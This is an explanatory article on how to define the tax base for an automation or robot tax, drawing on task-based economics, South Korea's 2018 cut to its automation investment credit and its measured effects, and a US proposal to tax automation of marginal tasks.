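# Defining the Tax Base for an Automation Tax When Capital Both Replaces and Augments Labor

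## Why the same machine can replace workers or help them

An automation tax is a tax, or a cut in a tax break, that legislators aim at technology doing work people used to do. The best-known kind is the robot tax. Some proposals would charge a firm for its equipment, others for the workers it lets go or for the computing power behind its artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each of these is a different tax base, meaning the thing or amount a tax rate applies to, such as income for an income tax, wages for a payroll tax, or litres for a fuel duty. Choosing a base for an automation tax is unusually hard because the same machine can eliminate one worker's job and make another worker more valuable, and the invoice for the machine doesn't show which effect it will have.

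Capital as a whole, meaning all the buildings, vehicles, equipment and software that firms use to produce things, is too wide a base for an automation tax, though it would be the simplest choice. It includes a hospital's scanner and an electrician's van, and the radiographer and the electrician would earn less without them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, note that a larger supply of capital can raise total payments to labor, since the two complement each other in production. A tax on all capital would therefore hurt some of the people it was supposed to protect. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, add that investors invest less when a tax falls on capital's normal return, the part of its earnings they need in order to invest at all.

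An automation tax has to distinguish between two kinds of investment. Labor-replacing investment lowers the demand for workers, even after accounting for any growth in sales. Labor-augmenting investment, also called complementary, raises the demand for workers or each worker's value to an employer. Both definitions depend on what happens after the purchase, which a tax office cannot observe when the machine arrives.

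### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Most economists who study the problem now start by dividing production into tasks, single pieces of work that a person or a machine can do. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat automation as the transfer of some of these tasks from people to machines. The transfer has two opposing effects. The displacement effect is the fall in labor demand when a machine takes over a task. The productivity effect is the rise in labor demand when lower costs increase sales, since the firm still needs people for the tasks it has not automated.

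New tasks create demand for labor, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Fiber-optic cable and occupancy sensors, for instance, gave electricians work that had not existed before. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of employment over the three decades before their article to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

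*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) expresses the change in wages as the productivity effect minus the displacement effect. In its model, more AI raises output per worker no matter how easily AI substitutes for labor. Wages rise if AI and workers complement each other well enough, although income still shifts toward the owners of capital, and they fall if AI is a perfect substitute. A tax that exempted every machine that raised output per worker would therefore exempt nearly all machines, including those that cut pay. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), drawing on the task literature, also concludes that a machine's net effect on jobs and wages can't be inferred from its productivity alone.

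Automation often hurts workers most when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. A firm will still buy the machine for the small saving, and the workers will still lose the task. But costs hardly fall, so sales hardly grow, and there is almost no productivity effect to offset the loss. A much better machine that took over the same task could leave more people in work.

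Labor-augmenting technology does not always benefit workers. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types: labor-augmenting, capital-augmenting, automating, expertise-leveling (tools that let less expert workers do what experts did) and task-creating. By "labor-augmenting" they mean only that workers do their existing tasks faster, as an electrician does with an electric cable stripper instead of a hand tool. This does not necessarily increase demand for electricians. If the price of installing cable falls faster than the amount of installation grows, installers earn less. Of the five types, the researchers consider only task-creating technology unambiguously good for workers, and they add that most real technologies mix several types. A law that exempted "tools that assist workers" would therefore exempt some tools that reduce payroll.

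Even a complete technical description of a product would not settle whether it replaces workers or helps them. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two pieces of software. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, reads work orders, prompts the worker through each job and checks the result by camera. Flex is the phone app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the underlying technology differs little and attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology", since Empowerment Companion is designed to support workers' autonomy and Flex to reduce it. They also concede that employers might find Empowerment Companion more profitable as a monitoring device. A tax base defined by technical specifications would treat the two products alike. Defining it by the buyer's intention would also be unreliable, because the buyer can change that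 intention a month later.

### How sales settle the outcome

Suppose a workshop employs 100 people to make 1,000 tables a week, then buys a machine that cuts the labor in each table by 20 percent. It now needs 80 people to make the same number of tables. To keep all 100, it must sell 1,250 tables a week, or 25 percent more (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If sales rise by only 10 percent, it needs 88 people. If they rise by 40 percent, it needs 112, which is 12 percent more than before it bought the machine.

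Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives the general form. Employment *L* equals the quantity that customers demand at price *p*, divided by output per worker *A*:

*L* = *D*(*p*) / *A*

In his model labor is the only cost and competition is strong, so the price falls in proportion to the rise in output per worker. A 1 percent rise in *A* then changes employment by roughly ε − 1 percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales grow when the price drops 1 percent. Employment rises if ε is above one and falls if it is below. For the workshop, a 40 percent rise in sales corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.5. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same machine would eliminate about 11 percent of the jobs.

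Real firms have costs besides wages, including the machine itself, which makes the jobs harder to keep. Suppose a table costs $100 to make, of which $60 is wages. Cutting labor by a fifth saves $12. If the machine costs $2 per table, the price can fall by 10 percent, and the workshop keeps its 100 workers only if the elasticity of demand is about 2.1. If a machine that does the same work costs $11 per table, the price can fall by just 1 percent, and the elasticity would have to be about 22, which is far too high to be plausible for tables. The second machine is an example of so-so automation.

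Demand also changes over time. Bessen reports that in American cotton textiles, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labor. Employment later fell, and the number of production workers in broadwoven textile mills dropped from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Trade explains some of that loss, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the longer decline in manufacturing jobs to technology and changing demand. When cloth was expensive, price cuts led people who owned few clothes to buy more, and later led people to buy cloth for curtains. Once they had both, further cuts sold little extra cloth. His journal article *Automation and Jobs* (2019) describes the same rise and fall in employment in steel and cars.

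An official who classified looms by their effect on jobs would have called them labor-augmenting for much of the nineteenth century and labor-replacing by the late twentieth. Bessen's evidence is a limited guide to AI because his model covers machines that make workers more productive, not those that replace them entirely, and he counts jobs only in the industry that bought the machines. Within those limits, his evidence still rules out any fixed list of job-destroying equipment.

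### Task, worker, firm and market

Even with perfect information about sales, whether the machine appears to replace workers or help them depends on which workers are counted. In the workshop example, suppose the machine does all the cutting, which used to occupy 20 of the 100 workers, while the other 80 assembled tables. The workshop's sales rise by 400 tables a week, but 300 of those sales are taken from rival workshops that still need one worker for every ten tables.

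| Level | What happens | Verdict on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The machine does all the cutting | Replaces labor |
| Worker | 20 cutters lose their task; demand for assemblers rises from 80 to 112 | Replaces cutters, augments assemblers |
| Firm | Employment rises from 100 to 112 | Augments labor |
| Market | The workshop gains 12 jobs and its rivals lose 30 | Replaces labor |

If the cutters can learn to assemble, the harm at the worker level mostly disappears. If all 400 extra sales had gone to new buyers rather than rivals' customers, the market would have gained 12 jobs instead of losing 18. The workshop's accounts don't show whether the cutters can retrain or where the extra sales came from. Studies of employment after firms adopt machines also differ in which of these levels they measure, and their results vary with that choice.

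In taxi driving, the same technology replaced some workers' skill and helped other workers. London cab drivers have long had to memorize the city's streets, which took most of them three to four years. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) points out that digital maps replaced this skill outright and that taxi drivers' wages fell. The same maps, together with ride-hailing apps, let almost anyone with a car do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times that number drove for Uber alone.

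Acemoglu and colleagues examine the same industry and decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker. They calculate that the earnings of taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 percent of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018. They grant that millions of people gained work they evidently preferred to the alternatives. The two groups of economists largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether to judge it by the position of the drivers whose expertise lost its value or that of everyone who could now drive for pay.

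Agrawal and colleagues also have a small model in which the same AI, automating the same task, can help or hurt workers depending on the skills of the available workforce. A job consists of two tasks, one that needs a rare skill and one that anybody can do, and the AI takes over the skilled one. If many unskilled workers are available, adoption opens the job to them, so employment and total wages rise and the premium for the rare skill vanishes. If every available worker already has the skill, adoption doesn't open the job to anyone new, and wages fall when the AI is expensive or when splitting the job in two wastes enough effort.

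Gans argues in *wtf is pro worker ai*, a reply to Acemoglu and colleagues, that their test would also count mass schooling as bad for workers, which nobody believes, because schooling made a scarce skill common and eroded the advantage of the few who could read. He recommends starting with what the market fails to price instead of grading technologies. This is useful for designing a tax because different market failures call for different tax bases.

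### Four purposes and what each would count

Legislators have mostly skipped this step. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that the American debate turned to which tax to adopt before anyone had said what the tax was for. They add that the usual aims conflict, because a tax heavy enough to slow the use of AI shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably slows AI very little. An automation tax could serve at least four purposes.

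One purpose of an automation tax is to replace lost payroll revenue. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to Korinek and Lockwood in *The future of tax policy* (2026), and payroll taxes alone supply about 36 percent. If wages shrink and profits grow, the Treasury loses money because it taxes capital income more lightly. A tax with this purpose should count whatever income or spending has replaced wages, and it does not need to identify the machine. It is unclear how much revenue has been lost so far. Bastani and Waldenström find in *AI, Automation and Taxation* (2024) that labor's share of national income, after depreciation, stayed roughly stable in most rich countries between 1995 and 2021, though it fell in the United States. Those figures predate the wide use of generative AI.

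Another purpose is to remove a bias in the tax code. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the United States taxes a firm much more heavily for hiring people than for buying algorithms to do their work, and they suggest equalizing the two at the margin. This approach measures the gap between two effective tax rates, which are the shares of an investment's return and of the cost of labor that go to tax after deductions and credits. An asset with no tax advantage over labor would owe nothing extra, even if it replaced many workers. Some optimal-tax models, which look for the rates that would leave people best off, go further and single out particular automated tasks.

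A tax can also charge firms for the harm to displaced workers. A firm choosing between technologies has no reason to consider the wages that people elsewhere lose because of its choice. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whose argument Korinek and Lockwood summarize, would therefore tax labor-displacing technology to discourage its use and steer inventors toward tools that complement workers. They expect the tax to stop steering inventors effectively once labor has lost most of its value. A tax base suited to this purpose would include the earnings that displaced workers lose, including those at other firms. The workshop would owe tax for its 20 cutters and for the 30 jobs lost at its rivals, even though its own payroll grew.

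The last purpose, redistribution, implies counting the gains of people who profit from automation, whether or not their machines displaced anyone. If labor's share of income falls, Korinek and Lockwood would redistribute mainly through taxes on consumption, which reach those gains when their owners spend them. They would also tax rents, the returns above what was needed to attract the investment, because taxing rents does not discourage investment. Gordon and Patel prefer stronger taxes on capital income generally. Under a tax on rents or capital income, a very profitable software company that never employed anyone it could replace would owe a lot, while a struggling factory that replaced half its staff with slightly cheaper robots might owe nothing.

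## South Korea's tax credit for automated equipment

In 2018, South Korea reduced its investment tax credit for automated equipment, which let firms subtract part of the equipment's price from their corporate tax bill. The reduction applied to all but small firms. It is the usual example of a robot tax already in force, though it counts as an automation tax only because cutting a tax break has the same effect on the buyer as a small charge on the machine. The case is worth studying closely because officials needed a written list of qualifying machines to run the credit, and economists have since measured how firms responded to the cut.

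### The 2018 cut

The credit was in Article 24 of the Restriction of Special Taxation Act. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version of April 2017, the article covers investment in "Facilities for Improving Productivity", and later articles contain separate credits for safety, energy-saving and environmental equipment. According to Braun's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026), a firm took the productivity credit in the year of purchase, could carry any amount above its tax bill forward for up to five years, and could not claim a second investment credit on the same asset.

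The rate depended on the size of the buyer:

| Buyer | Rate until 2017 | Rate from 2018 | Credit on $100,000 of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 7% | 7% | $7,000 in both years |
| Medium-sized firm | 5% | 3% | $5,000, then $3,000 |
| Large firm | 3% | 1% | $3,000, then $1,000 |

Braun gives the example of a medium-sized firm with $400,000 of taxable profit. At a tax rate of 24 percent, it owes $96,000 before credits. If it spent $100,000 on automated equipment in 2017, the credit reduced its bill to $91,000. The same purchase in 2018 reduced the bill to $93,000. The "robot tax" was therefore the $2,000 difference, or 2 percent of the equipment's price.

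Firms could also deduct depreciation, an asset's yearly wear, and those deductions did not change when the credit was cut. On a $100,000 asset written off evenly over ten years, they save the firm $24,000 in tax, worth $19,459 at the time of purchase when discounted at 5 percent a year. The old credit raised this to $24,459 and the new one to $22,459. Even after the cut, the firm therefore saved $3,000 more than it would have with no credit.

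*Industries Impacted by Quasi-Robot Tax South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations* (2026) incorrectly reports that the rate for large firms was cut from 7 percent to 3 percent. The 7 percent figure is the small firms' rate, not the large firms' old one, and using it makes the cut look twice as deep. The paper was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that wants governments to encourage automation. *Don't tax the robot* (2025), a Korea Times opinion piece on the same side of the argument, gives the correct figures.

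The new government cut the credit for reasons other than the four purposes of an automation tax. It took office in May 2017, after the impeachment of the previous president, and set out to reduce inequality and make taxes fairer. According to Braun, it withdrew tax breaks from large corporations so that smaller firms could compete with them, and it applied the lower credit to firms regardless of how automated they already were. The Korea Times reported in 2017 that the credit was due to expire at the end of that year and that the government proposed to extend it to the end of 2019 at rates up to two percentage points lower. One person quoted in the article said that the plan was "not about a direct tax on robots" but could be read as something similar. If the legislature had done nothing, a large firm's rate would have dropped to zero instead of 1 percent, so the 2018 law was a subsidy relative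 to existing law, even though it was a small tax relative to the 2017 rates.

Because the credit was meant to help smaller firms, its size depended on who owned the machine, not on how the machine affected workers' jobs. To count as small, a firm had to keep its sales under a ceiling that varied by industry, starting at 80 billion won (about $72 million), and its total assets under 500 billion won (about $450 million). It also had to be independent of any large business group. A small independent workshop could receive $7,000 for buying a $100,000 cutting machine, while a workshop with the same staff that belonged to a conglomerate could receive only $1,000 for the same machine.

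### Sorting by type of machine

Braun reproduces part of the list of eligible equipment. It includes computers for designing and making products, along with their printers, plotters and modems, and software for handling orders, deliveries and sales. For automatic production, it lists numerically controlled machines (which follow programmed instructions to shape a part), robot controllers, hydraulic valves, air compressors, and any machine whose microprocessor runs its main process. Automatic warehouses also qualify. A second category includes silicon wafer cutting and etching equipment, wire-winding machines, certain air-conditioning equipment, and textile spinning machines that run at 6,000 meters a minute or more.

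A list like this is easy to administer. A firm can tell before buying a spinning machine whether it is fast enough to qualify, and an inspector can check the manufacturer's data sheet years later. Neither has to estimate what would have happened to employment without the purchase. This ease of administration is the main argument for using equipment as a tax base, since an economist's definition of labor-replacing investment is much harder to apply.

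The entries in Braun's excerpt describe a device, what it does, or how fast it runs, but none of the criteria involves workers. An automatic warehouse probably takes over work that people with forklifts used to do. A backup power supply takes over nobody's work, and neither does equipment for etching modern chips, which was never done by hand. A design workstation can make a draftsman redundant or make an engineer more productive, depending on the office. All of this equipment earned the same percentage credit. The table workshop in the previous section would have received its credit for a numerically controlled cutting machine whether it ended up with 88 workers or 112.

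Since the credit is a share of the price, the 2018 cut also raised firms' costs in proportion to a machine's price, not the labor it saved. Suppose the workshop could buy either a machine that cost $2 per table or a so-so one that did the same work for $11. Losing two points of credit adds 4 cents per table to the first and 22 cents to the second. An equipment tax thus falls more heavily on so-so automation, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's analysis implies it should. But this effect is accidental, and the tax falls just as heavily on an equally expensive machine that displaces no one.

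The definition used in robot statistics is much narrower. The 2012 version of the international standard ISO 8373 defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator, usually an arm, that moves along at least three programmable axes. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, uses this definition to count installations worldwide. The economist Daisuke Adachi points out that it excludes any automation equipment without multiple axes, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which most people would call a robot. The definition also excludes most of what Korea's list covers, such as spinning machines, compressors and order-handling software.

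Replacing the list with the ISO 8373 definition of a robot would make the tax base clearer but provide no more information about jobs. A welding arm is a robot under the standard whether it takes over a welder's work or equips a new plant. The narrower definition would also make the tax easier to avoid. If the tax applied only to machines with three or more axes, suppliers would have a reason to sell pairs of two-axis machines instead of one arm.

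The difference between the two definitions affects how to interpret the evidence on the 2018 cut, because researchers measured robots while the credit covered far more equipment. Braun reports that Kang, Lee and Quach, who had access to Korean tax returns, put the credit at roughly $430 million for manufacturers in 2019, more than all other investment credits combined (*The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax*, 2024). Even at the highest rate, 7 percent, that amount implies more than $6 billion of equipment. At the average price Braun gives for a Korean-made robot, about $22,000, this spending would buy about 280,000 robots, well above the 199,481 installed in all of Asia in 2016. Imported robots and installation can cost much more, but most of the money probably went to other equipment. Braun's conclusion that the credit "largely encouraged investment in industrial robots" is hard to reconcile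 with these amounts.

Officials also wrote the list for a factory economy. Services account for about two-thirds of Korean employment, according to ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026), but apart from warehouse systems and business software, little in the excerpt would appear in an office, shop or clinic. An automation tax on the same base would miss most of the places where Koreans work.

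Other Korean tax incentives do take employment into account. Invest Korea's *Tax Deductions for Koreans and Foreigners*, a government guide, includes a separate credit for companies that increase employment. PwC's *Korea, Republic of* describes a deduction for small and medium-sized firms that, for tax years ending before 31 December 2022, was capped at 100 million won if the firm's number of regular employees did not fall. Officials can evidently compare a firm's headcount from one year to the next. They chose not to require this comparison for the productivity credit, so a firm could buy a listed machine, dismiss its operators and still keep the credit.

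### What firms did after the cut

*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2018 cut as a natural experiment, and Braun's dissertation contains a full version of the study. The data, covering 2014 to 2021, came from the robotics federation's count of new robots by industry and from Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts. Neither source identifies the firms that bought robots, so the researchers could examine robots only by industry, and firms only through their total investment and staffing.

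They first compared Korean industries where many firms lost part of the credit with industries made up mostly of small firms that kept it all. For each extra percentage point of affected firms, an industry installed 33 fewer robots a year after 2018, about 4 percent of the average before the cut. In another version of the comparison, installations in the most exposed industries fell about 76 percent relative to the least exposed.

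They then compared Korean industries with the same industries in Japan, which also uses robots heavily and has a similar income per person. The estimated coefficient of −0.360 in a count model implies that Korean installations fell by 30 percent relative to Japanese ones (1 − *e*^(−0.360)). The chapter's introduction gives the fall as 28 percent, which ITIF repeats. A second method, which estimates the fall as a number of robots instead of a percentage, gives 547 fewer per industry each year, but that estimate just misses statistical significance.

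There is a precedent for such a large response to a 2 percent rise in price, although the Korean response is larger still. Braun cites German evidence that firms cut investment by 17 to 20 percent when they lost a bonus depreciation rule, which let them deduct 40 percent of an asset's price at once. She calculates that the rule was worth $1,816 on a $100,000 asset, close to the $2,000 that Korean firms lost.

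Korean installations began to fall in 2017, before the lower rates applied. Braun dates the decline to the announcement. But a firm that learned in 2017 that its credit would shrink in January had good reason to buy robots early, so the announcement alone should have raised installations that year. Something else was probably depressing demand. The study finds that Korean and Japanese industries moved in parallel each year until 2018, which is somewhat reassuring. However, Japan's installations are also volatile, and robots are concentrated in electronics and car making, where a few companies' plans can change a national total.

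For individual firms the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change among affected firms after 2018 and subtracted the change among unaffected ones:

effect = (affected, after − affected, before) − (unaffected, after − unaffected, before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. To make the groups similar, the researchers matched firms by industry, legal form, age, assets, staff costs and past investment. Close matches were possible because losing credit often depended on whether a business group owned the firm, so an affected firm could be no bigger than its match. The researchers left out firms with operating profits above 300 billion won because the corporate tax rate on those firms changed in the same year.

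Affected firms reduced their yearly investment in fixed assets by about 3 percent of total assets relative to matched firms. This was nearly half the sample's average investment, which was 6 percent of total assets. Kang and colleagues found that about a quarter of large firms and 5 percent of small ones used the credit. If only a quarter of the affected firms had claimed it, and only they had reacted, they would have had to cut investment by about 11 percent of their assets, almost twice what an average firm invested in a year. A loss of 2 percent on the price of some equipment cannot plausibly explain a cut that large.

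More likely, the estimate includes the effects of other policies. In 2018 the government also cut the credit for safety equipment by two percentage points. In the same period it reduced research credits for large firms and raised taxes on major shareholders' capital gains. Several of these measures fell on the same larger companies that lost the automation credit, so comparing them with unaffected firms does not remove the measures' effects from the estimate. Braun argues that the cut was independent of how much firms automated, which is probably right, but that does not make it independent of the rest of the new government's program. Braun also acknowledges that the wider policy shift may have lowered firms' expectations.

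### Did they hire more people?

The employment results matter most for the tax base. If firms that lost part of the credit hired more people, the equipment on the list was, on balance, replacing workers. Holtmann and colleagues estimate that, across the full sample, employment at affected firms rose by 2.0 percent relative to unaffected firms. The standard error is 1.7, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 percent to a rise of about 5 percent. Their abstract says that affected firms "increased employment", but the chapter itself describes the average effect as statistically indistinguishable from zero. ITIF reports the employment result correctly, despite its mistake about the rates.

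The researchers found a clearer effect when they divided the firms by financial constraint, meaning difficulty in raising money. They measured it with the Hadlock–Pierce index, which is based only on a firm's size and age and ranks large, old firms as the least constrained. After the cut in the tax credit, employment at the less constrained half rose by about 4 percent, which was statistically significant, while total investment did not change. The more constrained half reduced investment by about 5 percent of assets and did not measurably increase employment.

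The researchers interpret the results to mean that firms with money to spare bought fewer robots and hired people instead, while firms short of money just bought less. This fits the pattern, but nobody observed these firms' robot purchases. The study shows only that robot installations fell somewhere in their industries, so the firms with money to spare may have bought as many robots as before. The interpretation also requires a clearer difference between the two groups than the study found. Their employment estimates are 4.3 and 1.9 percent, and the gap is within the statistical error.

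Unconstrained firms had more employees after the cut, but their spending on staff did not rise by a statistically detectable amount. The researchers infer that the new jobs were mostly low-paid. This is weak support for a tax meant to protect workers' incomes, because the firms may have needed more workers without being willing to pay much more for labor in total.

Unconstrained firms' sales also rose, by about 6 percent, and their operating profit rose by much more. Holtmann and colleagues conclude that the old credit had led these firms to buy machines they did not need. Growing sales could also explain the extra staff, even if firms did not replace robots with people. To trace the gains back to investment, the researchers used the tax cut to predict each firm's investment, then used the predicted investment to explain its sales and profits. This method fails for unconstrained firms because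 the cut did not change their total investment. The F-statistic, which measures the strength of the prediction, is 0.19, while economists usually want at least 10. One of the resulting estimates for operating profit is −627, while most of the others lie between 3 and 30. The claim that the credit led firms to buy unneeded machines therefore depends on the simpler before-and-after comparison.

Kang and colleagues found similar results using a different comparison, based mainly on the law's revenue thresholds rather than business-group membership. According to Braun's summary, they too found less use of robots. Among firms with revenues between 50 and 200 billion won, employment rose by about 3.8 percent and earnings per worker fell. Both teams estimated an employment increase of roughly 4 percent with different comparison groups, which makes a real effect more believable, at least in part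 of the economy. However, both studied the same reform, so another policy introduced alongside the credit cut could have biased both estimates.

These results also apply to individual firms, not to the labor market as a whole. Holtmann and colleagues matched each affected firm with an unaffected one in the same industry, and the two may well compete for orders and staff. If an affected firm hired ten people away from its match, the comparison would show a difference of twenty jobs even though none had been created. Investment could shift in the other direction if small firms that kept the 7 percent credit won business from larger rivals and expanded.

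If the 4 percent figure is right, the listed equipment, taken together, replaced labor in the firms where the effect appeared. But the figure does not separate the effects of each type of equipment. Automatic warehouses might account for the whole effect while workstations and power supplies increased hiring, and a tax on the entire list would cover all three. Braun also cites a Finnish study in which firms used a technology subsidy to make new kinds of products, not to replace workers. To define an equipment tax base that covers only the machines that replace labor, a legislature would need an employment estimate for each type of machine and would have to revise those estimates as demand changed.

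### From factory machines to AI data centers

The purpose of Article 24 soon changed. In a later text of the Act from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, it is the "Integrated Investment Tax Credit", and the neighboring article that had contained the safety credit was deleted on 29 December 2020. Korea became more generous again in April 2023, when a law raised the credits for "national strategic technologies" such as semiconductors and brought back a temporary investment credit after twelve years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *More Tax Benefits for Actual Investments This Year*.

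Officials still use a technical list to decide which facilities qualify. In a rule change that went out for comment in September 2025, the Ministry of Economy and Finance added data centers that mainly provide artificial intelligence services to the facilities that earn the strategic-technology credit. That credit falls under the article of law that people abroad remember as the first robot tax. In March 2026 the ministry's successor, the Ministry of Finance and Economy, proposed adding plants for environmentally friendly ships and a special electrical steel, along with "smart" safety control systems.

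Data centers make an equipment tax base harder to defend. When a factory bought a robot, the firm that claimed the credit also employed the workers the robot might replace. With AI, these are usually different firms. A cloud company buys the servers, and an insurer that rents its AI service may then need fewer clerks. If Korea replaced the credit with a tax on equipment, the cloud company would owe it on every server, including those that help scientists or translate for tourists, while the insurer would owe nothing for its AI use because it bought no equipment.

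Some of the Korean debate has moved from taxing machines to taxing the use of AI. By September 2025, proposals in Korea and elsewhere included a token tax, a charge on the units of text or other data that AI models process. The Korea Times opinion piece that reported these proposals opposed the tax and called for the government to restore a 10 percent tax credit for automation instead. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* similarly argues that governments that need revenue should reconsider how they tax profits, capital gains or consumption, and should not tax AI use, tokens or computing power.

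In early 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor resisted the company's plans for humanoid robots, and the argument spread well beyond the company. Chinese factories had accounted for more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2023, and ITIF warned that Korean manufacturers would become less competitive if they held back. ITIF had taken this position for years, and its *All Automation Is Good Automation* (2021) advised Korea to expand its tax incentives and let companies decide whether automation should replace workers or enhance them. Under the old credit, Article 24 had always left that choice to the buyer.

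Korean evidence doesn't suggest that robots and AI belong in one category, either. A Bank of Korea paper described in The Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption* found slower job growth at firms that adopted robots but some job creation from AI. Ji-yeon Jang of the Korea Labor Institute is more worried about people who have not yet been hired, writing that companies expecting better AI are already hiring fewer young workers. Such a company may not have bought anything yet, so the lost jobs would not show up in a list of machines or a count of robots.

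## The proposal to tax automated tasks in the United States

Korea's credit covered machines on a list, regardless of the work they did. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) propose a narrower tax base that includes only the capital firms use in tasks people can still do almost as cheaply. Machines used in other tasks would owe only the ordinary taxes on capital. They first measure how heavily the United States taxes workers and machines, then work out when an extra tax on automation would leave people better off.

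### How heavily the United States taxes workers and machines

Suppose a machine earns 5 percent a year after wear, and investors keep 4.5 percent after every tax. Its effective tax rate is 10 percent. In symbols, with *r* as the return investors keep and *r*<sub>f</sub> as the return the machine earns before tax:

τ<sub>k</sub> = 1 − *r* / *r*<sub>f</sub>

Nobody can look up *r*<sub>f</sub> in a company's accounts, so Acemoglu and colleagues calculate how much a machine must earn before a firm will buy it. For a corporation that raises the money by selling shares, the answer is:

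*r*<sub>f</sub> = (*r*<sub>e</sub> + δ) × (1 − ατ<sub>c</sub>) / (1 − τ<sub>c</sub>) − δ

Here *r*<sub>e</sub> is the return shareholders require before their own taxes, δ is the machine's yearly loss of value, τ<sub>c</sub> is the corporate tax rate, and α is the share of the machine's price that the firm can deduct from its profits, discounted for any delay. If the firm deducts the full price in the year of purchase (full expensing), α equals one. The corporate tax cancels out of the formula, and only the shareholders' personal taxes remain.

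Borrowing lowers the rate further, because firms can also deduct interest. In 2011, for example, the law allowed full expensing, corporations paid an average tax of 26.4 percent, and bondholders paid about 17 percent on their interest. At those rates the formula for debt gives an effective tax of about −13 percent, a subsidy. The published estimates average over shares, debt and different kinds of company.

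The effective rate on labor consists mainly of a payroll tax of 15.3 percent for most earners and an average income tax of about 10 percent. The economists also count 35 cents of every dollar spent on benefits such as health insurance, since studies suggest workers value that dollar at only 65 cents.

These calculations give a tax rate on labor of 25.5 percent. Adding the welfare payments that people lose when they find work brings it to 33.5 percent. The rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the tax cuts of 2017. Faster deductions account for about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s. The Congressional Budget Office had published higher rates for capital, mainly because it left out temporary deductions that Congress kept renewing.

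### The threshold task

The model behind the proposal ranks all tasks by how well people do them compared with machines. Let ψ<sub>l</sub>(*x*) be a worker's output in task *x* and ψ<sub>k</sub>(*x*) a machine's. The ratio ψ<sub>l</sub>(*x*)/ψ<sub>k</sub>(*x*) rises along the ranking, so machines have their greatest advantage at the bottom and people have theirs at the top. If a worker costs *w* and a machine costs *R*, firms automate task *x* whenever:

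ψ<sub>l</sub>(*x*) / ψ<sub>k</sub>(*x*) ≤ *w* / *R*

Firms therefore automate every task up to some threshold, θ, and hire people for the rest. At θ, the machine and the worker cost the same, so automating that task saves the firm nothing. Automating tasks just below θ saves very little, and the machines that do them are the so-so machines described in the first section.

The economists then imagine a planner, a government that sets taxes to make households as well off as possible while raising a fixed amount of revenue. The planner's best rates are:

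τ<sub>k</sub> / (1 − τ<sub>k</sub>) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × 1/ε<sub>k</sub>

τ<sub>l</sub> / (1 − τ<sub>l</sub>) = [μ / (1 + μ)] × 1/ε<sub>l</sub> − ϱ / (1 + μ)

The elasticities ε<sub>k</sub> and ε<sub>l</sub> measure how much the supply of capital and of labor grows when the after-tax reward rises by 1 percent. μ reflects how badly the government needs revenue. ϱ is the gap between a worker's pay and the least that worker would accept, which exists because wages don't fall far enough for everyone who wants a job to find one. The planner sets a lower tax on whichever of capital and labor has the more responsive supply, and lowers the tax on labor further because employment is already too low.

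With elasticities of 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labor, and a gap of 15 percent, the best tax rates are 26.65 percent on capital and 18.22 percent on labor. The United States had nearly the reverse in the 2010s, with the higher rate on labor. Under the best rates, the planner adds no automation tax because the prices firms face already reflect the cost to society of workers and machines.

The automation tax has a role only if something prevents the government from reaching those rates, such as a limit on how far it can cut taxes on labor. If a worker costs an employer $100, the worker keeps $74.50 after tax and, given the 15 percent gap, would have accepted about $63. A machine that does the same work for $99 saves the employer $1, but society spends roughly $99 to free up time that the worker valued at $63. Blocking that purchase barely reduces productivity and keeps a worthwhile job. Blocking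 a $20 machine would be a mistake, because the machine costs less than the value the worker places on the time it frees.

The planner therefore chooses a threshold θ*, somewhat below the one firms would choose, and sets two rates:

tax on capital in task *x* = τ<sub>k</sub> if *x* ≤ θ*, and τ<sub>k</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub> if *x* > θ*

The extra rate τ<sub>A</sub> is the automation tax. With other taxes as they were in the 2010s, the best rate is 10.15 percent, so firms would automate a task only if that cut its cost by more than this percentage. The table workshop from the first section could replace $12 of labor per table with a machine costing either $2 or $11. The $11 machine would cut the cost of the task by about 8 percent, so the workshop would keep employing its cutters. The $2 machine would cut it by 83 percent and owe no automation tax. Under the Korean approach, both machines would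 lose tax credit equal to a share of their price.

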